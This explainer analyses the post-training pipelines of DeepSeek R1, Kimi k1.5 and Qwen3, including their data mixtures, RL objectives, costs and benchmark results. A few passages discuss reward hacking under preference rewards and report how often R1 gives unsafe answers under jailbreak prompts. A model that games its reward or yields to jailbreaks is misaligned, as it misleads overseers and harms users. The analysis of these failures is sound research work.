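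The non-reasoning examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of them from V3's SFT dataset and added software engineering tasks, such as repairing programs and building web pages. For some prompts, V3 first wrote a chain of thought about who the user was and what they needed, in short conversational paragraphs. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought. DeepSeek says these chains of thought help the model notice format constraints and interpret requests, but reports no test of this. Human annotators checked the outputs for accuracy.

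The dataset has 804,745 examples. The shares below follow from DeepSeek's counts and average lengths:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

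DeepSeek describes this as about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* gives the same three-to-one split. The domain counts differ slightly, with 626,933 examples outside the general category. Some of the software engineering data may be counted under code.

The mixture is much more lopsided by tokens than by number of examples. General examples are short, so they supply only about 6% of the tokens. The standard SFT loss weights every token equally, so if DeepSeek used it unchanged, mathematics and code dominated the stage meant to broaden the model. Nearly all the examples contain a single exchange, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer conversations.

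DeepSeek restarted from the base model for the large SFT stage, rather than continuing from the checkpoint that reasoning RL had produced. The appendix on training settings covers both SFT stages together and states that "we fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base for 2-3 epochs". The supplement to the *Nature* version repeats the statement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers R1, instead describes the SFT as continuing from the RL checkpoint. That is a natural reading of DeepSeek's main text, which presents the stages as a single sequence.

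Because of the restart, the final R1 weights went through only two phases of post-training, SFT on 804,745 examples and then 1,700 steps of RL. InstructGPT used the same order. R1-Zero, the cold start and reasoning RL influenced R1's weights only through the text they helped produce. R1-Zero supplied the traces for the cold start, and Dev2 wrote the reasoning examples for the large SFT stage. DeepSeek alternated between SFT and RL to make better training data.

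DeepSeek doesn't explain why it restarted. It may have wanted to avoid inheriting the narrow behavior of a model at the end of RL, as the *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* developers did. Restarting also fits how DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, also for two or three passes, which makes V3-Base in effect a seventh, much larger student model.

Very little reasoning ability seems to have been lost in the transfer. Dev3's weights had never been through RL, yet it scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for Dev2, the model that wrote its reasoning data. Dev3 also scored higher on CNMO (77.3% to 73.9%) and slightly lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (95.4% to 95.9%). The AIME gap is little more than one problem out of 30, so it is safer to conclude that Dev3 matched Dev2 than that it did better. A student model can outscore its teacher, though,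 because the filter removes the teacher's wrong answers.

Scores rose most clearly on other benchmarks, from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider, from 72.0% to 78.1% on IF-Eval, and from 55.8% to 62.1% on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek credits the Aider and AlpacaEval gains to the general examples and the software engineering data. Much of the improvement recovered skills that DeepSeek-V3 already had from conventional post-training, since that model scored 49.6% on Aider and 86.1% on IF-Eval.

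The stage also lowered C-Eval from 91.9% to 86.4% and SimpleQA from 28.2% to 24.9%, almost exactly V3's scores on both. Across the recipe, C-Eval scores were about 86% for the models trained last with SFT (Dev1 and Dev3) and about 92% for those trained last with RL (R1-Zero, Dev2 and R1). SimpleQA follows a similar pattern. The RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and practice with that format may have helped on C-Eval, but it cannot explain the SimpleQA pattern because SimpleQA isn't multiple-choice.

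### General RL and its 400-step limit

The last stage continued from Dev3 and combined three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

DeepSeek scored reasoning prompts with the same kind of rule-based rewards as in R1-Zero, and general prompts with a reward model plus a format reward. It also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 1.0 to 0.7, because higher values produced incoherent text in this stage.

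DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers assigned at random. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

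The helpfulness model scores only the final summary of an answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the chain of thought, since harmful content can appear there.

DeepSeek used general prompts and reward-model scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. If the batch size stayed at 32 questions, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts, about a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts DeepSeek had prepared.

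The evidence for reward hacking is a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while Codeforces performance fell. The *Nature* supplement shows that the run lasted about 700 steps and plots the Codeforces success rate on a scale from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was at most about 8 percentage points. The run is a reason to limit training on this reward, but it doesn't show that 400 steps is the right limit. It also doesn't prove that the model was exploiting the reward, because a model that practices mostly on conversation could become worse at programming even with a perfect helpfulness reward. To distinguish between these explanations, DeepSeek would have needed people to judge whether the answers that earned high rewards were more helpful.

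*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives a different reason for introducing preference rewards so late. It says they became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is plausible, but DeepSeek reports no run that used preference rewards earlier.

General RL produced the recipe's largest gains on open-ended tasks, raising AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% and ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%. However, both the reward and the benchmarks relied on language models as judges. V3 chose the winning answers for the reward model's training data using ArenaHard's prompt format, and GPT-4 Turbo scored both benchmarks. Some of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that language models rate highly, rather than better answers.

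Human votes are somewhat reassuring. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for answer style. But the ranking includes only the finished R1, not Dev3, so we can't tell from it how much of R1's popularity came from general RL.

DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics at this stage marginal, and on AIME and LiveCodeBench they were below 2 points. But R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage, and its Aider score rose by 8.5 points. DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of those rewards from that of the extra reasoning training.

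On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for V3. Adding jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, raised the rates to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. With the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, both models' rates under jailbreaks fell below 5%, but people who run the open model themselves don't get that filter automatically.

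Much of the unsafe material appeared in the reasoning, even though the safety reward covered the reasoning too. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 without the filter scored 35.0 when graders saw the whole response and 58.0 when they saw only the final answer (higher is safer). DeepSeek reports no safety scores for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, so general RL may have made R1 safer than Dev3 while still leaving it less safe than V3.

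### The bill, and where R1-Zero still leads

DeepSeek reports these costs, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Part of the project | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out earlier spending on the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at roughly $6 million. DeepSeek's table also has no separate line for human annotators or for the company's trial runs with a smaller model on older GPUs.

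R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the GPU-hours, but its only contribution to R1 was a few thousand traces, which people and other models then rewrote. A developer that already had a good source of long chains of thought could skip R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it partly to find out whether RL alone would work, so it would be unfair to attribute all of those GPU-hours to making the cold-start data.

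R1 went through more training stages than R1-Zero but scores lower on some benchmarks. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8% for R1-Zero, and 78.8% on CNMO, compared with 88.1%. On AIME, it gained less than 2 points. The CNMO gap matters most because that exam is more recent than the base model's training data.

The simplest explanation is that R1-Zero had more RL. DeepSeek doesn't state how many steps of reasoning RL it ran for R1, but the GPU-hours allow a rough estimate. R1-Zero completed 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or about 53 per hour. R1's training took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs, which at the same speed is about 4,200 steps. Subtracting the 1,700 steps of general RL leaves about 2,500 for reasoning RL. The true number could be lower because the 80 hours may include SFT, and because R1 wrote long answers from the start, while R1-Zero's early answers were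 short and quick to generate.

Interconnects describes reasoning RL as running "until convergence". If the scores had levelled off after a few thousand steps, more training would have done little, and the lower scores would suggest a problem with the cold start. Its human-style traces might have taught the model to reason in ways that are easier to read but less effective. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw chains of thought may have potential beyond "current human priors". But if reasoning RL stopped before the scores levelled off, the lower scores are not evidence against the cold start.

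R1-Zero and R1 also differ in the answer length allowed during training. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit late in training, whereas DeepSeek reports no R1 stage with a limit above 32,768 tokens. But DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens when it tested the models, so R1-Zero did not win by writing longer answers in the tests. Any advantage from the higher limit must have come from what R1-Zero learned in training. The language reward may also have contributed to the gap, though it had little effect on mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter test.

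### Were all four stages necessary?

DeepSeek calls both SFT and RL "indispensable" to its pipeline. RL lets the model find ways of reasoning that human examples would not teach it. DeepSeek says SFT covers tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no reliable reward and where RL alone would risk reward hacking.

The scores support the first half of that argument better than the second. Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15 points over the cold start. But on open-ended questions, large-scale SFT, which included 177,812 general examples, raised the AlpacaEval score by about 6 points. A short run of general RL then raised it by more than 25, using the kind of imperfect learned reward that DeepSeek distrusts. SFT may still have been necessary for that gain, but DeepSeek did not test general RL without it.

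DeepSeek's discussion of software engineering suggests that SFT can also help when answers are slow to check. Programs can check software engineering work, but the checks are slow and would delay RL throughout training. DeepSeek therefore applied little RL to these tasks, and R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for V3. For future versions, DeepSeek proposes rejection sampling on software engineering data, or running the checks in parallel with training. With rejection sampling, a developer can run each check once and then train repeatedly on the answers that passed.

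The larger problem is that the table follows a single sequence of models. Every stage adds training, so a higher score after a stage doesn't show that it was a better use of compute than the alternatives. To find out what the large SFT stage contributed, DeepSeek could have run general RL directly on Dev2. It could also have extended reasoning RL by the GPU-hours that the last two stages used, to see whether changing methods was better than continuing. To measure the effect of returning to the base model, it could have run the same SFT from Dev2's weights. DeepSeek published none of these comparisons.

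DeepSeek sampled the 600,000 reasoning answers from Dev2, although using R1-Zero would have been the most direct shortcut and R1-Zero scored higher on AIME, CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Dev2's answers were already readable and in one language, so DeepSeek could filter them instead of rewriting them.

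## Kimi k1.5: supervised stages first, then one reinforcement learning phase

DeepSeek gave R1 most of its general training data after reasoning RL. Moonshot AI put such data before RL when it trained Kimi k1.5, a model that accepts both text and images. Moonshot's Kimi Team described the recipe in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the R1 preprint. It has three stages:

1. General SFT: training on about a million text examples and another million that combine text with images.
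2. Warm-up: a small SFT stage on long chains of thought, which serves as the cold start.
3. RL: one phase of outcome RL on text and image problems with known answers.

The main Kimi k1.5 model had no SFT after RL. It scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, a gap of less than one problem out of 30. The two companies started from different base models, so the scores can't establish which post-training recipe is better, but they show that a developer could come close to R1 on this exam without returning to SFT after RL.

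### General data before reasoning RL

Moonshot gives this breakdown of its text examples, which adds up to 925,000:

| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General question answering | 500,000 | 54% |
| Coding | 200,000 | 22% |
| Mathematics and science | 200,000 | 22% |
| Long documents (summaries, translation, questions) | 20,000 | 2% |
| Creative writing | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The image examples include charts, text in pictures, visual puzzles and science problems with diagrams, but Moonshot doesn't say how many of each.

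For non-reasoning tasks, human annotators produced a seed dataset, and Moonshot trained a model on it. The model then gave several answers to each new prompt, and annotators ranked them and improved the best one. For mathematics and code, Moonshot used rejection sampling because it considers automatic checks more accurate and efficient than human judgment for these tasks. It trained k1.5 on both sets of answers before RL, with one pass at a sequence length of 32,000 tokens and another at 128,000.

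This order risks letting RL erode what SFT taught. R1-Zero became worse at following format instructions during RL, and Moonshot describes no reward for helpfulness or instruction following that would have protected k1.5. The little evidence available is reassuring, since a version of k1.5 trained to give short answers scored 87.2% on IF-Eval, above R1's 83.3%. However, Moonshot notes that this score came from an intermediate model, and it published no IF-Eval score for the long-reasoning version, where damage from RL would be easiest to see.

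### The warm-up

Moonshot built the warm-up dataset from its RL questions. It used prompt engineering to get long reasoning traces from a model and kept those whose answers it had verified. It wanted traces in which the model plans before starting, checks intermediate steps, reconsiders mistakes and tries alternative solutions.

R1's cold start had a similar purpose, but DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model. Moonshot lists its warm-up after general SFT, so the model could presumably already answer questions and follow instructions. Moonshot says the warm-up improved performance across reasoning tasks, but it doesn't report a score, the number of examples, or an RL run without the warm-up.

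### Questions that are hard to guess

Outcome RL rewards a correct answer even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. Moonshot tried to reduce this problem by excluding multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can guess, and proofs, which are hard to verify. DeepSeek also left out proofs, but it kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

For general question answering, Moonshot also asked a model to guess each answer without any reasoning and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. This filter removes a question 57% of the time if the model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer, and 90% of the time if it has a 25% chance.

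Moonshot then had an SFT model answer each question ten times and estimated the question's difficulty from the share of correct answers. This let the company filter out most of the trivial questions before RL began.

The same mathematical answer can be written in different forms, such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$, so Moonshot trained two reward models to compare responses with a reference answer, each on about 800,000 examples. The classic model outputs a single number, while the chain-of-thought model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the classic model was right about 84.4% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 98.5%, though Moonshot doesn't say how many verdicts it checked. Moonshot used the chain-of-thought model in RL, which left fewer mistakes that training could exploit.

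Moonshot often had to create the tests for coding problems. It had k1.5's base model write programs that generated 50 test cases per problem, then ran 10 known-correct submissions against them. Moonshot kept a test if at least 7 of the 10 submissions gave matching results, and kept a problem if at least 9 of the 10 passed all its remaining tests. Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, 323 entered the training set.

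### The RL update

At each iteration, Moonshot freezes a copy of the current model, $\pi_{\theta_i}$, and looks for a model that earns more reward without moving too far from that copy:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y,y^*)\right]-\tau\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_i}(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^*$ the known answer, $z$ the model's chain of thought and $y$ its answer. The reward $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets how strongly moving away from the frozen copy is penalized. The method is a variant of mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that measure the size of each step in a way suited to the problem, here by KL divergence.

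The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y,z\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(y,z\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y,y^*)/\tau\right)}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 25% of the time. If $\tau=1$, the solution multiplies the weight of every correct answer by $e$, or about 2.72, which raises the success rate to 48%. If $\tau=0.5$, the success rate rises to 71%. Moonshot doesn't report the value it used.

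The formula describes the ideal model but doesn't say which network weights produce it. Taking logarithms gives an equation that the ideal model satisfies for every possible answer:

$$r(x,y,y^*)-\tau\log Z=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y,z\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y,z\mid x)}$$

Moonshot trains the model to make the two sides as close as possible, by minimizing the squared difference between them. Since the equation holds for any answer, the training data need not come from the very latest version of the model. Moonshot samples $k$ answers from the frozen copy and replaces $\tau\log Z$ with their mean reward $\bar r$, which it found works well. The resulting update direction is

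$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j\mid x)\,(r_j-\bar r)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_j,z_j\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The $(r_j-\bar r)$ term raises the probability of answers with above-average reward for their group and lowers the probability of the rest. The squared term pulls each answer's probability back towards its value in the frozen copy. After the update, the new model becomes the next frozen copy.

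Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. If only one is correct, it gets +0.94 instead of the +3.87 it would get under GRPO, so a rare correct answer has much less influence.

Like GRPO, the method omits the value network, which PPO uses to predict reward. Moonshot left it out partly for efficiency, but also hypothesized, without testing it, that a value network would discourage useful mistakes. With a good value network, training would penalize a wrong step even if the model later corrected it. A reward for the final answer instead reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery.

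### Long answers and their cost

Moonshot wanted k1.5 to search for solutions within one long answer. Older systems used tree search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and a second model estimates which are promising. A chain of thought can also try a path, judge it and go back, so Moonshot treated the maximum answer length as a search budget and extended RL to a context of 128,000 tokens, about twice R1-Zero's final limit.

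Very long answers can delay training, because the rest of the system may have to wait for the slowest one. Moonshot's solution, partial rollouts, caps the number of tokens an answer can use in one iteration. If an answer reaches the cap, the system saves it and continues in the next iteration. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, for example, a 100,000-token answer would take four iterations, and four successive versions of the model would each write part of it. The system can leave older segments out of the loss, and it stops answers that start repeating themselves.

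Answers also grew longer during RL, which improved accuracy but raised costs. Moonshot therefore added a length reward. For an answer of length $L_i$, in a group whose shortest and longest answers have lengths $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$,

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives $\lambda_i$, and a wrong answer receives $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative. Suppose the answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens:

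| Answer length | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot multiplies this number by a weight, which it doesn't report, and adds it to the accuracy reward.

In early experiments, the length reward sometimes slowed the initial phase of training, so Moonshot turned it on only later. The table suggests a possible reason. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the length reward is the only signal left, and it penalizes the longest attempts even though the problem may need a longer one.

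### Which problems to practise on

Moonshot used two methods to spend more of its compute on useful problems. Curriculum sampling starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones, because early in training the model rarely solves hard problems and so learns little from them. Prioritized sampling tracks the model's success rate $s_i$ on each problem and draws the problem with probability proportional to $1-s_i$. It therefore draws a problem with a 20% success rate eight times as often as one with a 90% success rate.

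Prioritized sampling draws problems the model never solves more often than any others, even though these give no accuracy signal, just as under GRPO. Moonshot does not report testing prioritized sampling on its own.

Moonshot tested a curriculum by comparing two runs. One sampled uniformly from a mix of easy and hard problems for about 40 iterations. The other, the curriculum run, did the same until iteration 24 and then used only hard problems. Moonshot says the curriculum run performed significantly better, but it shows the result only as a curve, on an accuracy scale from 0.30 to 0.65, and doesn't name the benchmark. Because the two runs differed only after iteration 24, the experiment supports concentrating on hard problems late in training but doesn't test the advice to begin with easy ones.

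### Can repeated SFT replace RL?

Moonshot also compared its RL method with ReST, a form of repeated rejection-sampled SFT that never lowers the probability of a wrong answer. Over about 50 steps on 11 mathematics and science tests, Moonshot's method reached higher accuracy with the same number of samples. Moonshot attributes the difference to learning from wrong answers.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because Moonshot published curves without final scores. The overall accuracy plot runs from 0.50 to 0.66 and the 2024 AIME plot from 0.15 to 0.40, so the gaps were at most about 16 and 25 points. Moonshot doesn't state the model's size or say whether it repeated the runs.

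Training on wrong answers may not explain the whole difference between Moonshot's method and ReST either. Moonshot's method also gives more weight to correct answers on harder problems and pulls the model back towards the frozen copy, and ReST does neither. Xiong and colleagues nearly matched GRPO by training only on correct answers and using PPO's corrections for stale data. Moonshot says the gap between ReST and RL is smaller in other domains.

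Still, the result suggests that developers who replace RL with repeated rounds of rejection-sampled SFT would need more samples to reach the same accuracy on long reasoning problems, although each round is simpler to run. It is unclear whether ReST would eventually catch up, since 50 steps is a short run.

The experiment does not test alternating SFT with RL, because ReST had to find good solutions without RL. In R1's recipe, rejection-sampled SFT came after reasoning RL and only had to copy solutions that RL had already made common. It did this well, since the resulting model matched its RL teacher on AIME. ReST's slowness at finding solutions therefore doesn't show that rejection-sampled SFT is bad at passing them on.

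Moonshot could have tested whether alternating SFT and RL helps by continuing one RL checkpoint in two runs with equal compute, one using only RL and the other using a round of rejection-sampled SFT followed by RL. It would also have needed to test writing and instruction following, because R1's large SFT stage was partly meant to improve those skills.

### Model size against answer length

In another experiment, Moonshot trained a smaller and a larger model on the same data and plotted each checkpoint's accuracy against its average answer length. The larger model was better at first, but the smaller one reached comparable accuracy by writing longer answers. Moonshot fitted a straight line to each set of checkpoints:

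| Benchmark | Smaller model: gain per 1,000 extra tokens | Larger model: gain per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.9 points | 8.1 points |
| OMNI-MATH500 | 3.3 points | 6.4 points |
| AIMO 2024 | 3.3 points | 6.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

On three of the four tests, the larger model gained more from each additional token. Moonshot concludes that developers who want the best possible score should train a large model with a long context, but that a small model with a long context may suit a limited budget.

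These slopes don't show how much the extra tokens improved accuracy. Later checkpoints had both longer answers and more training, and training could have improved accuracy in other ways. To isolate the effect of length, Moonshot could have taken one checkpoint and capped its answers at different lengths.

### Making the answers shorter

After RL, Moonshot tried to transfer k1.5's reasoning ability to a version that uses far fewer tokens. It compared four methods:

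- Weight averaging takes the average of each weight in a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, with no further training.
- Shortest rejection sampling draws eight answers to each question and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one.
- DPO uses the shortest correct answer as the better half of each pair. The worse half is a longer answer that is either wrong or correct but 1.5 times as long.
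- Long-to-short RL starts from an RL checkpoint that balances accuracy and length, then runs another RL phase with the length penalty and a much lower maximum length.

Long-to-short RL gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used, scoring 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. Moonshot's shortest model scored 88.2% on MATH-500 with about as many tokens as models that don't write long chains of thought. Moonshot shows the results for weight averaging, shortest rejection sampling and DPO only as points on a plot, where every model averages under roughly 1,500 tokens on MATH-500.

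The published scores for the two versions of k1.5 are:

| Benchmark | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 60.8 |
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 94.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics with images) | 38.6 | 31.0 |

The second RL phase may have caused little of the drop from 77.5% to 60.8% on AIME that accompanied shorter answers. Moonshot's plot of the four methods includes the long model they started from, and its AIME scale stops just above 60%, so that model must have scored well below 77.5%. This fits Moonshot's statement that it chose a checkpoint for its balance of accuracy and length.

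Only shortest rejection sampling returns to SFT after RL. In the plotted comparison, Moonshot applied it to a model it had already made by weight averaging, and the result was less efficient than long-to-short RL. The most efficient path was therefore two RL phases in a row rather than alternating SFT and RL. Moonshot wanted the later training to shorten the reasoning, whereas DeepSeek wanted R1's later stages to broaden the model. Moonshot suggests repeating long-to-short training and long-reasoning RL in turn, which could alternate SFT and RL if the shortening step used SFT, but it reports no such experiment.

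### What k1.5 leaves untested

Moonshot published no scores for k1.5 after general SFT or after the warm-up, so readers can't tell how much of the final 77.5% on AIME came from RL. DeepSeek did publish scores for each of R1's intermediate checkpoints. Moonshot also omits the model's size, the number of RL problems and the length of the final RL run. It did not release the weights, so outside researchers can't measure what each stage contributed.

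Moonshot never explains why it put SFT first. It gives reasons only for the RL phase, which it presents as a way around the limited supply of good pre-training data and as a simpler alternative to tree search and step-by-step rewards. It reports no run that began RL from the base model and none that added general SFT after RL. So k1.5 is evidence that SFT followed by RL can work very well, but it doesn't show whether another round of SFT would have helped.

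### Later Kimi models

Moonshot kept the same basic order for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large pipeline for generating examples of tool use, followed by a joint RL stage in which the model trains in real and simulated environments. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of blog notes, places the generated examples in the SFT stage and says some came from running real code, so programs could verify the results. K2's RL stage also let the model practise general skills, which k1.5's RL had no reward for. It combined checkable rewards with scores the model gave its own answers against written criteria, which *Kimi K2* says was done to extend training to open-ended tasks.

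*Kimi K2.5* (2026) again lists SFT and joint RL, this time on text and images, so that training on each would improve performance on the other. Its "zero-vision" SFT stage has no image examples, while k1.5's had about a million.

The recipe changed more with Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot describes RL across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, and says this helps the model combine skills and complete long tasks. Diogenes / Oratis's independent study notes on Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, give the order as SFT, then RL for nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level, then on-policy distillation from those experts into one model. K3 therefore still begins with SFT, but it replaces the single joint RL phase with nine specialized ones and then needs distillation to combine their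 skills.

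## Qwen3: reasoning first, then merging in direct answers

Moonshot gave Kimi k1.5 its general SFT before RL, but Alibaba returned to SFT after RL when it trained Qwen3. Alibaba wanted one model with both a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly. Alibaba had previously offered separate models, such as Qwen2.5 for direct answers and QwQ-32B for reasoning, and it expected a combined model to be cheaper and simpler to run.

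Alibaba's Qwen Team described the recipe in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The family has eight models, but only the two flagships went through the full recipe. One is Qwen3-32B, and the other is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. The recipe has four stages:

1. Cold start: a small amount of SFT on long chains of thought written by QwQ-32B.
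2. Reasoning RL: GRPO on 3,995 questions with checkable answers.
3. Thinking mode fusion: SFT on a mixture of reasoning answers and direct answers.
4. General RL: RL on more than 20 kinds of task.

Qwen3's stages follow a similar order to R1's, but Alibaba ran the third stage, a second round of SFT, on the RL checkpoint, whereas DeepSeek restarted from the base model. Qwen3 therefore entered that stage with all the weight changes from reasoning RL, and the additional SFT could damage them.

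### The cold start

Alibaba collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to find and remove questions that are hard to check, such as those that have several parts or ask for open-ended writing. It also removed questions that the older model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so that Qwen3 would not learn to rely on superficial guesses.

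QwQ-32B then wrote several answers to each remaining question. When it failed every time, human annotators assessed the answers. For the other questions, Alibaba discarded answers that were wrong, very repetitive or apparently guessed, and answers whose summary disagreed with the reasoning. It also removed answers that mixed languages inappropriately or looked too similar to its validation questions.

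Alibaba used only a selected part of the surviving data. It wanted this stage to teach basic patterns of reasoning without pushing for a high score. It recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible, reasoning that a light cold start leaves the model more room to improve during RL. Alibaba doesn't report how many examples it used and published no run with a larger cold start. The Seed1.5-VL Technical Report found that a stronger cold start led to a stronger model after RL. Both views can be right, since better examples could make a cold start stronger without making it longer.

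The cold start was small, but after it the model was already good at mathematics. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 70.1% on the 2024 AIME when RL began, about 9 points below QwQ-32B, whose answers it had been trained on. Some of that ability must have come from pre-training, which included about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Without an AIME score for the base model, readers can't tell how much came from pre-training and how much from the cold start.

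### Reasoning RL on 3,995 questions

For RL, Alibaba chose questions that the cold start had not used, that the cold-start model could learn from, that were as hard as possible within that limit, and that together covered many subjects. The set had only 3,995 questions, about a twentieth of the number of reasoning prompts that DeepSeek lists for R1. Choosing hard but learnable questions may explain why so few were enough. GRPO gets no training signal from a question that the model always or never solves, so a small set of questions at the edge of the model's ability can provide more signal than a large set of easy ones.

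The 235-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps, more than 5 points above QwQ-32B. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, but the two counts are hard to compare because Alibaba doesn't give Qwen3's batch size or number of answers per question, saying only that large values of both helped. Qwen3 would have needed about 31,000 answers per step to match R1-Zero's total number of answers in 170 steps.

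Alibaba also used off-policy training, in which the model learned partly from answers that an earlier version of it had written. This gets more updates out of each answer, which helps because answers thousands of tokens long take a lot of compute to generate.

To keep the run stable, Alibaba controlled the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

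$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

If the model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps raising the probability of whatever has worked. Once the answers in a group look alike, GRPO has little to compare. Alibaba kept entropy steady or slowly rising, and reports that reward and validation scores improved throughout a single run without anyone adjusting the settings. It doesn't explain how it controlled entropy, and it published no run without that control for comparison.

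### Thinking mode fusion

After reasoning RL, the model was good at long reasoning, but Alibaba had not yet trained it to answer directly. For the third stage, Alibaba built an SFT dataset with both long-reasoning answers and direct ones.

The direct answers cover coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, question answering, role-play and many languages. Alibaba checked their quality with automatically generated checklists and added more translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data. For the reasoning answers, Alibaba gave the cold-start questions to the model that had just finished RL and filtered its answers by rejection sampling. Qwen3 therefore trained on these questions twice, first with QwQ-32B's answers and then with its own.

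A flag in the user or system message sets the model's mode. In the direct-answer examples, the answer still begins with the markers that open and close a block of reasoning, with nothing between them. This keeps the format the same in both modes and lets developers force a direct answer by writing the empty block themselves and having the model continue from there.

Thinking is the default, so some reasoning examples have no flag. Alibaba inserted several flags at random into longer conversations and trained the model to follow the most recent one.

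Qwen3 lets users limit the length of its reasoning by setting a thinking budget. At the limit, the system cuts off the reasoning and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now, and the model answers from its unfinished reasoning. Alibaba says it never trained the model to do this, and attributes the ability to fusion, since an interrupted chain of thought falls between a full one and an empty one. Accuracy rose smoothly with the budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. But Alibaba didn't publish the same test on the model from before fusion, which might also have been able to answer from unfinished reasoning.

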